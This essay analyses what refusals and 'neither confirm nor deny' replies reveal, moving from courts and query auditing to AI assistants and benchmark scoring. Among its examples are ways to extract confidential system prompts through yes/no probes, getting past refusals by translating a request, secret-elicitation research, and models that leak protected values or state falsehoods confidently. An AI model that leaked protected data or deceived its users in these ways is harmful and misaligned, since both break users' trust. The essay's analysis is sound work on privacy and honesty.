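An agency can lose its right to refuse by talking about the subject elsewhere. In 2013 a US appeals court rejected the CIA's Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that it had records on drone strikes, because the agency had already acknowledged having some. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts this with the privacy group's own case against the National Security Agency, in which the court found no official acknowledgment despite widespread press reports. The courts looked for official statements, but readers also draw conclusions from the press, so a refusal can remain lawful when it no longer keeps the information secret.

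Organizations sometimes make private exceptions to a policy of refusing to comment. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told courts under oath that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man known as Agent X was its informant, but an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he was (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). Anyone who hears MI5 decline to comment now has to consider that it may comment privately when that suits it. A predictor's operator would create the same doubt by giving favored clients forecasts that the predictor withholds from the public.

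Courts can also reveal what a government has refused to confirm or deny. On 19 November 2026, a British tribunal publicly confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order that can require a company to keep the technical ability to help with surveillance. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) treats the judgment as an example of judges scrutinising claims to neither confirm nor deny.

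On the same day, the government applied its policy to a much less sensitive question. A member of parliament asked how well an online portal for recruiting spies had performed in its first year. The government had announced the portal in a press release, but the minister replied only that the government does not comment on intelligence matters, according to UK Parliament's *Intelligence Services* (2026). Anyone could have predicted this reply from the subject of the question, so it doesn't indicate whether the portal succeeded.

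### Can a person refuse consistently?

Agencies face such questions on a few subjects, but someone who wants to keep secrets without lying may face them on any subject. An example on the discussion site LessWrong involves a witness in court. A lawyer asks whether the witness ever slept with a certain man in New York, and the witness refuses to answer. The witness also refuses to answer about Chicago, but says "no" about Miami. Until then, the witness might have been refusing on principle. The "no" shows that the witness answers when the truth is harmless, so the two earlier refusals now strongly suggest that the answer was "yes" in both cities.

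In *Meta-Honesty*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody can keep their refusals uninformative in everyday life. Suppose someone who hid a fugitive last night says that they can't confirm or deny what they were doing. This protects them only if they say the same after every quiet evening at home, when they might have been hiding a fugitive instead. They could never answer anything, because so many ordinary questions have some possible answer worth hiding. The police also won't know about the habit, so it won't persuade them. Yudkowsky accepts that consistent refusal works on narrow topics, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons or who wrote an anonymous story.

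For everything else, he suggests a code that permits lies in extreme cases, as long as people are completely honest about what those cases would be. This is also a published rule, but it would work badly for a predictor, because if people knew the predictor would lie to prevent a bank run, it couldn't calm anyone by announcing that a bank was sound. The judge in the Scappaticci case made the same point about blanket denials.

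*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, a reply to Yudkowsky, proposes weakening every answer instead of withholding it. Friends could agree in advance that every statement about their lives carries an unspoken "or I don't want to tell you about what I did". "I went to bed early" would then be honest even if the speaker had spent the night hiding a fugitive. If the speaker has something to hide only one night in 100, listeners can still be fairly confident that the speaker went to bed early.

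This works less well when secrets are common. In the hospital ward example, where one weekend in five is bad, suppose the predictor announced "10%, or I would rather not say" every weekend, good or bad. The managers would learn nothing from it and would keep estimating the risk at its average of 24%.

*Glomarization FAQ* (2023) describes one person's attempt to live by a strict rule of refusing any question that has a possible answer they would want to conceal, whether or not that answer is true. To keep the rule practical, they weigh how much honesty would hurt them if the embarrassing answer were true against how much it would help them if it were false. Whatever the true answer is, they refuse to tell the police whether they committed a crime, but would give their address to collect a million-dollar lottery prize.

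The author published the rule mainly to have a dated record to show people, which partly answers Yudkowsky's point about the police. Keeping to the rule was harder, and in a 2024 addendum the author admits to sometimes telling the truth in the heat of the moment. They conclude that following a rule matters more than designing the ideal one.

A predictor can follow a rule of consistent refusal more easily than a person can, because its operator can publish the rule and have software apply it every time. But a general-purpose predictor, like a person, can be asked about anything, so consistent refusal is practical only on topics narrow enough to list.

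### What a database gives away by refusing

Computer scientists have studied the same problem formally in databases that answer statistical questions about secret records. A program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal an individual's value. These refusals can themselves reveal the data, a problem Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim address in *Simulatable auditing* (2005) and *Denials leak information* (2013).

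Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give the example of a database that holds three people's secret scores. Someone asks for the total and gets 15, then asks for the highest score.

The highest score can't be below 5, because three scores below 5 can't add up to 15. If it is above 5, say 7, the auditor can safely answer, because the person asking won't know whose score it is. If it is 5, all three scores must be 5, so the answer would reveal them all. An auditor that checks the real scores will therefore refuse only when all three are 5, and anyone who knows how it works can deduce the scores from the refusal.

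The solution is to decide without looking at the scores. Knowing only that the total is 15, the auditor can check whether any possible scores would make the answer revealing. Three 5s would, so it refuses whatever the real scores are. Such an auditor is *simulatable*, because an outsider with the same list of questions and past answers could predict each refusal. If H is the hidden data and K is everything the outsider already knows, then a refusal that depends only on K changes nothing:

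P(H | K, refusal) = P(H | K)

An auditor that looks at the data can also reveal protected information by forgetting its own refusals. In another of Shmatikov's examples, scores run from 0 to 100 and nobody may learn a score to within one point. The auditor refuses to give the total of the first two scores, which it does only if both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then answers that the second and third scores total 50. This means the second score can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50. The harmless-looking answer reveals the scores the auditor had refused to disclose, much as the witness's "no" about Miami revealed what he had refused to say.

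Simulatable auditing can require refusing questions that are almost always safe to answer. Suppose 20 patients each either have a disease or don't, and someone asks how many have it. The answer reveals individual diagnoses only if it is 0 or 20. If each patient is equally likely to have the disease or not, the chance of either answer is about one in 524,000. But because those answers are possible, a strict simulatable auditor must refuse the question every time.

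Shmatikov points out that this difficulty suggests looking at the actual data, which brings back the original leak. An operator could instead accept a small risk and use public information to estimate the chance of a revealing answer, answering whenever that chance is below some limit. The auditor would then have to answer even if all 20 patients had the disease, because people could infer from an exceptional refusal that the answer was 0 or 20.

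### Why a few random refusals don't help

A less demanding idea is to hide the important refusals among random ones. *Glomarization FAQ* suggests that someone who robs a bank on 1% of days could refuse to answer on 2% of days, or 10% to be safer. But if they refuse on every day with a robbery and on 2% of days overall, half of their refusals follow a robbery, so a refusal raises the chance that they robbed a bank from 1% to 50%. Refusing on 10% of days still raises it to 10%.

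Suppose 10% of banks are short of cash, and a predictor always declines to discuss those banks and a random share of the sound ones.

| Sound banks it declines to discuss | Chance that a bank is short of cash, given a refusal | Share of all questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 5% | 69% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 36% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

Random refusals weaken the signal, but they remove it only when the predictor declines every question. The chance that a bank is unsound, given a refusal, drops below 50% once the predictor declines to discuss about 11% of sound banks, so a moderate number of random refusals might prevent a run. But depositors may panic at a much lower chance.

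People can also learn more about a bank by asking again. If the predictor declines half of the questions about sound banks and makes a new random choice each time, three refusals in a row raise the probability that a bank is short of cash to 47%, and five raise it to 78%. To prevent this, the predictor has to make the random choice once for each bank and stick to it, even when people reword the question.

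In the comments on *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, one reader defends randomising by arguing that it only has to create deniability, since a person asking without usable proof can't act on their suspicion. That may be true of an employer or a prosecutor, but depositors don't need proof to withdraw their money.

Refusals chosen at random, without regard to the answer, reveal nothing about it. But a predictor that randomly declined half of all questions about banks would still answer questions about half of the banks that were short of cash, and could start the runs its refusals were meant to prevent.

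### Which refusal rules are simulatable?

The rule "We never forecast bank failures" makes refusals simulatable, meaning that anyone can predict them from the question alone. A refusal therefore reveals nothing about the bank. But if 900 of 1,000 banks are sound, the predictor withholds reassuring answers about all 900 to protect the other 100.

The topic also has to be broad enough to cover related questions. If the predictor won't forecast a bank's failure but will forecast whether its shares will halve or its cash machines will work next Friday, people can work out what it is withholding. The operator therefore has to list related questions in advance. If the operator adds a question only after someone has asked it and the answer is alarming, the new refusal will be informative.

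The operator should also adopt the rule in quiet times. *Glomarization FAQ* points out that when someone switches from answering "no" to refusing, people can tell that something has just happened. If an operator waited until a banking panic to ban forecasts of bank failures, people would suspect it had seen a worrying forecast.

The policy "We decline when no self-consistent forecast exists" sounds just as neutral, but outsiders can work out when it will lead to a refusal only if they already know the reaction function. The ward's reaction function depends on when managers act and how full the ward is. If the hospital publishes its bed counts and the managers' cut-off, anyone can work out that no forecast would be correct this weekend. The refusal then reveals nothing new, because the managers already know the weekend is bad. If only the predictor has the bed counts, its refusal reveals that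 the weekend is bad.

The predictor could instead base its refusals on public information. Suppose flu figures published every Thursday flag two weekends in five, and half of the flagged weekends turn out bad. The predictor could decline on every flagged weekend and answer 10% on the rest. Managers would then learn nothing new from a refusal, because the flu figures already imply a 45% risk of overflow if they do nothing. They call in extra nurses only when the risk is above 50%, so they wouldn't do so here.

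| When the predictor declines | Weekends declined | Weekends on which it withholds a correct forecast | Average risk of overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On bad weekends only | 20% | 0% | 12% |
| On weekends flagged by the flu figures | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| Every weekend | 100% | 80% | 24% |

Declining only on bad weekends is the only rule here that reveals information, and it halves the average risk because managers respond by calling in nurses. Making refusals uninformative would therefore deprive the ward of useful forecasts and lead to more overflows. Uninformative refusals make more sense for the bank, where people would respond to an informative refusal by starting a run.

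The release rule that Bengio and colleagues propose isn't simulatable in general, because the harm from answering can depend on the answer, as it does when someone asks whether a bank is short of cash. An operator could fix this by having a separate program use only the question and public information to decide whether to decline, before the predictor makes a forecast. That program couldn't leak the forecast because it would never receive it. People would still have to trust the operator to run the published program without exceptions. Outside inspectors could test this by running the program themselves and comparing its refusals with the operator's.

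### Silence by lottery

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke use random silence for a different purpose in their counterfactual oracle, a design for an AI system that only answers questions. A lottery decides whether anyone reads each answer. Suppose the system seals a random 1% of its answers and is later scored on them by comparing them with what happened. People read the other 99%, which are not scored.

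The aim is to stop the system from choosing forecasts for their effects. Its score depends only on answers that nobody read, so it can't improve the score with a self-fulfilling forecast. Its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer. Silence in the sealed cases is also uninformative to people who know about the lottery, because the lottery doesn't depend on the answer.

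The lottery withholds only one answer in 100, but the operator must leave those answers sealed even when they might be alarming. If staff could break the seal whenever the system predicted a disaster, people would take an intact seal as a sign of safety. The lottery also doesn't keep dangerous information from the public, because people still read 99% of the answers.

The system's answers can also be wrong for the people who read them. On a bad weekend at the ward, the system answers 80%, which is the risk if nobody reads the forecast. Managers who read it call in nurses, so 80% is no longer the risk they face.

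Heitzig (2026) makes this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* to proposals by Bengio, Fornasiere and their colleagues to ask an AI only how likely an event would be if its answer had no effect. The objection applies equally to the lottery. The answer is a forecast for a situation where nobody reads it, so it doesn't fit the situation of people who have read it if the outcome depends on what they believe. Heitzig would rather have the system forecast what happens once people have read its answer, using a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

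The objection is less serious for managers who are still deciding what to do, because they need to know that the risk is 80% if nobody acts. But managers may act even if nobody reads the answer. Suppose a local newspaper has already warned that the ward will be full, so the managers plan to call in nurses. The risk if nobody reads the forecast is then 20%, so the system answers 20%. If the managers take this as reassurance and cancel the nurses, the risk rises to 80%. A conditional forecast would have avoided this mistake by giving the risk both with and without the extra nurses.

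### Counting the lost answers

Whether uninformative silence is worthwhile depends partly on how common the secret is. In the earlier rumor example, where 30 rumors in 100 are true, a predictor that contradicts 80% of the false ones clears 56 sound banks. But when it stays silent about one of the other 44, people should raise their estimate of the chance that the bank is in trouble from 30% to 68%.

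If the predictor never commented on such rumors, people would put the chance at 30% for each of the 100 banks. Suppose depositors run when they think the chance is above 50%. Complete silence would then deprive people of 56 useful denials but prevent 44 runs, 14 of them on sound banks.

Now suppose that only five rumors in 100 are true. A predictor that contradicts 80% of the false ones clears 76 banks and stays silent about 24, including the five in trouble. People who hear nothing put the chance of trouble at about 21%, which isn't enough to start a run. Complete silence would withhold 76 useful denials without preventing any runs.

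## What do an AI assistant's refusals give away?

A simulatable auditor works because a programmer writes its refusal rule and software applies it every time. An AI assistant built on a language model has no such rule. Its developer trains it on examples of what to decline, so its refusals can vary with the wording and language of the question. Users often don't know whether it is withholding anything, or what.

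As in the bank example, what a refusal reveals depends on how often the assistant refuses when there is something hidden and how often it refuses when there isn't. The hidden thing may be a confidential instruction, a private fact, a judgment that the user means harm, or a ban on a topic.

### Secret instructions

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that it processes before the user's first message. Some companies want to keep these instructions confidential. One reason is that a detailed list of dangerous things not to reveal can itself be dangerous, according to the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025).

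Under that version, if a user probes for confidential instructions, the model should refuse without confirming or denying what they contain. OpenAI's example is a system prompt that bans the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions include that word, the model should decline to answer. OpenAI explains that the model would have declined even if the prompt didn't include the word. The refusal rate is then 100% in both cases, so the user learns nothing from a refusal.

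A less direct question can upset this balance. Suppose a user quotes a phrase and asks whether the model recognises it. If the model refuses only when the phrase comes from its instructions, the refusal confirms the user's guess.

OpenAI notes that a refusal can reveal only one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, but that a determined user could rebuild a confidential text from many of them. One bit is the most a yes-or-no question can reveal on average, but a single refusal can change a belief a great deal. If a guess has a 1% chance of being right and the model refuses only right guesses, a refusal raises that chance to 100%. The average gain is only about 0.08 bits per question because 99 in 100 such guesses are wrong.

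In 2025, OpenAI addressed this by letting the model lie as a last resort. It ranked responses from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information. The model could lie only to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential, by answering as if it didn't know them. This makes the two refusal rates equal again, at zero. But because the policy is public, users have reason to doubt the model's denials about its instructions, as with the blanket denials in the Scappaticci case.

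The model could avoid lying by declining every question about whether it recognises a phrase, but most such questions are harmless, and OpenAI also treats needless refusals as a fault. If a user asks about the ban on "delve" and the developer hasn't marked it as confidential, the model should say that it can't use the word.

Another option is to publish the assistant's instructions. Anthropic publishes system prompt text for its Claude models, including an instruction to direct questions about Anthropic's programming interface to a documentation site. If Claude declined to discuss a published instruction, users could look it up and would have little reason to suspect something worse.

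On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced its 2025 rules with a version that has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, but singled out the rule against lying for discussion. The ranking above is therefore best taken as OpenAI's 2025 policy.

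These documents describe intended behavior, and actual refusal rates may differ. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of its Model Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, includes a similar warning. OpenAI has built a set of tests to measure the gap between intended and actual behavior in its own models, and Guo and Wolfe introduced them in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

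### Private facts

Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations and read their users' files, so they hold facts that are appropriate to share with some people but not others. In the 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a woman who has told the model she is pregnant. According to KIberblick, the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

Refusing to answer could reveal private information just as well as answering would. Suppose 50 people share an office assistant that can see everyone's calendar, and two of them have private medical leave in June. The assistant tells colleagues who is free in June, but declines to discuss those two and, by mistake, one other person. A refusal raises the chance that someone has medical leave from 4% to 67%. To protect the two, the assistant would have to decline questions about everyone's availability in June,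 or answer only "not available" for anyone who is away for any reason.

KIberblick reports that OpenAI also wants the model to answer fully and correctly when asked how it used stored context. That suits the woman asking about her own data, but a colleague who asks why the assistant left June out of a schedule shouldn't get the same explanation. The assistant therefore needs to know who is asking before it decides how much to explain.

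Some refusals state the secret outright. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested nine configurations of AI agents on 20 adversarial tasks, five times each, with a protected value already in the material the model was processing. The final answer contained the value in 52 of the 895 trials that counted, or about 6%. In 27 of those trials, the model quoted the value while declining the request, and in the other 25 it complied.

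Three of the nine configurations never leaked the value, so this failure is avoidable. But the experiment gave every model the value beforehand, so a clean result shows only that the model didn't repeat it. Having a separate program decide whether to decline before the model receives the value, as suggested earlier for forecasts, would prevent this kind of leak altogether.

Models can also refuse when they should answer. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) includes a case in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was supposed to reveal a fact to anyone who gave the correct access phrase. A user gave the phrase and the model still refused. Mistakes like this annoy honest users but make refusals less informative. If a model refused every wrong phrase and no right ones, a refusal would prove the phrase wrong. If it also refused 20% of right ones, a user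 who thought a phrase had an even chance of being right would still give it a 17% chance of being right after a refusal.

A model that refuses flawlessly may still give a secret away in its other answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models built to keep secrets, including one about the user's gender. Auditors uncovered more of the secrets when they used techniques designed for the purpose, some of which used only the models' outputs while others examined their internal workings. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes involuntary leaks in the writing of models told to hide a single word. Similarly, if a predictor declined to forecast whether the ward would overflow but then drafted a staff schedule with six extra nurses, the managers could infer that it expected an overflow.

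### Judging the person who asks

Sometimes a model refuses to give harmless information solely because of the user's apparent purpose. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks for it, but not for someone who wants help building one. The refusal reveals how the model has classified the request, but nothing about geometry, since the formula for the volume of a sphere is in any school textbook.

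A refusal is weak evidence that the user means harm. Suppose one request in 1,000 has a harmful purpose, and the model refuses 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals concern a user who means harm. At these rates, an employer who took every refusal in staff chat logs as a sign of bad intent would nearly always be wrong, even though the model refuses harmful requests 18 times as often as harmless ones.

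A refusal can reveal more when a user proposes their own theory. If someone describes a dangerous procedure and the model refuses only when the procedure would work, refusing confirms that it works. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should respond to such probing as if it weren't aware of the dangerous use. Refusing all questions of that type would also make refusals equally common for procedures that work and those that don't, and it wouldn't require a lie. But it would turn away people with ordinary questions about chemistry.

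### Mapping restricted topics

Outsiders can work out which topics a model declines by asking it enough questions. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built an automated crawler to do this. They tested it on Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose safety training data are public, so they could compare the results with a known list. The crawler found 31 of 36 restricted topics within 1,000 prompts.

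They also ran it on Llama-3.3-70B and on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of the same Llama model with further training for reasoning. The two models refused substantially different topics. If both refuse a topic, it is hard to know whose choice it was. If only the DeepSeek version refuses it, the later training is more likely the cause, although a developer can also create a refusal by accident.

Outside researchers can embarrass a developer by mapping which topics its model refuses, but the map makes individual refusals less revealing because users can see that the model declines the whole topic. The map can therefore supply some of the predictability that a simulatable rule needs, provided the model really does refuse by topic, regardless of what its answer would be.

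Refusals by topic aren't always that regular. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on tasks involving personal information. Refusal rates differed considerably across models, languages, and categories such as health, finance and location. If an assistant declines to read out a medical record in one language but does so in another, anyone who can translate the request can get around the refusal. *MultiPriv* also points out that frequent refusals can hide what a model is capable of. Its scores don't separate models that can't extract a private fact from models that can but won't, much as a predictor's silence doesn't show whether it lacks an answer or is withholding one.

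Telling users that information has been withheld can reveal the information itself. When local law forces a model to leave something out, OpenAI's 2025 rules require the model to state in each affected response what type of information was removed and why, without disclosing the information. This works if the law bans a whole subject, but it can fail if the law bans a single fact. Suppose a court has forbidden anyone to report that a footballer has obtained a gagging order. If the notice appears only when the model has removed something, a user who asks whether the footballer has such an order will learn that the footballer does. To prevent this, the notice would have to accompany every answer about gagging orders, including answers about people who have none.

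### "Uncertain" as a cover story

Many automated systems abstain when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) examines how an institution could abuse this. A lender that wanted to avoid a certain group could alter its model to report low confidence for those applicants. The model would then abstain on them, and the lender could blame uncertainty for the delay or denial.

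Refusal rates alone can't show whether a lender is using its model's abstentions to discriminate. If the model abstains on 40% of applicants from one district and 5% elsewhere, the lender may be discriminating, or people in that district may have short credit histories that make them harder to assess. It is more useful to compare the model's confidence with how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that reports 55% confidence should be right about 55% of the time. If it reports 55% for 200 applicants from the district but gets 190 of them right, someone has probably lowered its confidence.

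*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) summarises an audit that Rabanser and colleagues base on this comparison. The auditor checks the model's confidence against a reference set of cases. The lender also has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show the reported confidence came from the deployed model without revealing how the model works. Otherwise the lender could pass the audit with one model and use another on customers.

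A forecaster can't prove its ignorance by saying "I don't know". The audit partly solves this problem because it can show that the model's reported doubt matches its record, at least for the kinds of case in the reference set. If that set includes nobody from the targeted district, the audit may not catch the lender.

The method would need adjusting for forecasts that people react to. Suppose that whenever a predictor gives the ward an 80% chance of overflowing, it seals the forecast and declines to publish it. The managers take each refusal as a warning and call in nurses, so the ward overflows only 20% of the time. An auditor who compared the sealed forecasts with these outcomes would find a large error, although each forecast was right about the risk if nobody had acted.

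### Declining to forecast

In one example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company, which is close to asking for a forecast. The model should decline to give direct financial advice, but offer to look up analysts' reports and set out the cases for and against. OpenAI marks a reply that only lists general considerations as a violation. The refusal depends on the type of advice, so it needn't reveal whether the model expects the shares to rise. But if the model spends five paragraphs on the case against and one on the case for, the user may conclude that the model expects them to fall.

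The other example concerns a man who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks if she will ever forgive him. The model should reply that it can't predict this, because forgiveness is deeply personal, and offer to talk about rebuilding trust. OpenAI rules out reassuring him that she surely will. Whether the refusal reveals anything about his chances depends on how the model answers other users. If it encouraged people with good prospects and told only the others that it couldn't predict, the man would have reason to think his prospects were poor.

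Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should not avoid a topic solely because it is controversial, on the grounds that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a form of agenda. The same applies to elections. An assistant could still decline to forecast an election because it lacked recent polls, but it shouldn't decline just because supporters of one party would dislike the result.

OpenAI also wanted the factual part of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases an objective question. This consistency matters for refusals too. Suppose someone asks an assistant in three different wordings whether their new business will survive the year. The assistant declines each wording 60% of the time if it rates the prospects as poor and 20% of the time if it rates them as good. If both ratings were equally likely beforehand, one refusal raises the chance that the assistant rates the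 prospects as poor to 75%. Three refusals raise it to 96%, if the refusals are independent for a given rating.

If the inconsistency is unrelated to the rating, refusals reveal nothing about the forecast, but the assistant is still bad at withholding it. If it declined each wording 40% of the time whatever the rating, 94% of users who tried three wordings would get at least one answer. An operator can test whether refusals are inconsistent and whether they depend on the forecast by having the model produce sealed forecasts for a large set of questions, asking each question in several wordings, and comparing refusal rates for high and low forecasts. Counting refusals without the sealed forecasts would reveal only the inconsistency.

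Explaining a refusal can reveal more than the refusal itself. In the earlier ward example, one weekend in five is bad. Suppose the predictor also lacks data on a quarter of weekends, good and bad alike. It can use the same message for every refusal or give the specific reason each time.

| Message | Share of weekends | Chance of a bad weekend |
|---|---|---|
| "No forecast this week" (used for both reasons) | 40% | 50% |
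| "The data are missing" | 25% | 20% |
| "Any number would become false once announced" | 15% | 100% |

Managers who get the single message put the risk of overflow at 45% and don't call in nurses. Separate messages are more open and better for patients, because managers then call in nurses on the 15% of weekends when they know they need them. For a bank, a message that identified the troubled cases this precisely would start a run, so the operator would do better with the single message. The operator could still be open about the policy by publishing both reasons in advance and explaining that its refusals won't specify which one applies.

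## Do scoring rules reward silence or guessing?

How often an AI system declines depends partly on how its developers grade it. Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests and adjust training to raise those scores, so a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" favors models that always answer. For forecasts, the grade can come from a *scoring rule*, a formula that calculates a score from the forecast and the outcome. The usual scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a false forecast or a refusal can score better than an honest answer.

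### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a test gives R points for a right answer, W for a wrong one and A for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns pR + (1 − p)W points on average. That is more than A when:

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow's 1970 work with the result that answering only above such a threshold is an optimal *reject rule*. For example, suppose a program reads medical scans and can pass any scan to a doctor. If a right reading gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and passing the scan to a doctor scores 0, the threshold is 80%. A reading with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.5. The program should send more scans to the doctor when a batch is difficult, but the threshold stays the same.

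### Tests that pay for guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a main reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Even a random date, with about one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average under this grading than admitting ignorance.

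Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer with errors. The problem is worse when developers also train on a benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the training reward is zero for any response without the right number. Such training never reinforces declining, even when the model can't work out the answer.

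As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave such instructions to 11 leading models, with penalties of up to 100 points. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than about 99% likely to be right.

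Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because different uses call for different thresholds. A student revising for a quiz may want a guess, but someone asking how many people a lift can carry doesn't. If a test hides its penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher can depend on a number that neither was given. Stating it lets one model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it declines.

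### Do models respond to the penalty?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. It also tests a simple way to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. With a note in the question that declining would earn half credit, equivalent to a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

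All four models declined more often as the stated stakes rose, but not often enough. Without the double check, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Smaller models may decline because of how the instruction is worded rather than because of the penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the rate, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

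Moon then gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. A high rate of refusals is therefore poor evidence that a system is weighing its confidence against the penalty for an error. To find out, a tester has to change the stated penalty and see whether the refusal rate changes too.

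A model that applies the threshold perfectly still needs a sound estimate of its own reliability. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, compared 12 models' stated confidence with their results on 38 tasks and found it too high. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on questions it gets right 65% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 3. It will answer, because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 0.4 points per question. Asking models how much effort a task had taken usually predicted failure better than asking how confident they were, so developers might do better to base refusals on reported effort.

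Another remedy is to have a separate program withhold the model's answers when estimated confidence is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't produce more answers. In Moon's tests, this worked well at a threshold of 50% when the program's confidence estimates came from similar questions. When the estimates came from a different set of questions, it did worse at 75% than giving the model "I abstain" as an answer option.

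Penalties for wrong answers can also train a model to decline every question. If right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 3, a model that is right half the time loses an average of 1 point per question by answering everything. Declining everything scores zero, so training may settle on that before the model learns to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could end this way.

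*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to give both an answer and a confidence. The training reward is a point for a right answer, minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In the simplest version, an answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average if the stated confidence is p, which is 0.81 for a 90% chance and 0.09 for a 30% chance. This average is never negative, so the reward doesn't encourage silence, but it also doesn't encourage presenting a guess as a fact.

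### Benchmarks that charge for errors

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It adds a point for each right answer to a factual question, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, with totals scaled from −100 to 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis (2025) said that Anthropic's models ranked high because they gave few wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked high mainly because they gave more right ones.

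Scores have risen sharply since then. In the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The improvement is probably larger than the increase in scores, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The published figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. With no penalty, Fable would win by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would win by about 45 to 2, if neither model changed its answers.

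Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model doesn't get right. On its own, this rate rewards silence, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In a September 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model of about a billion parameters.

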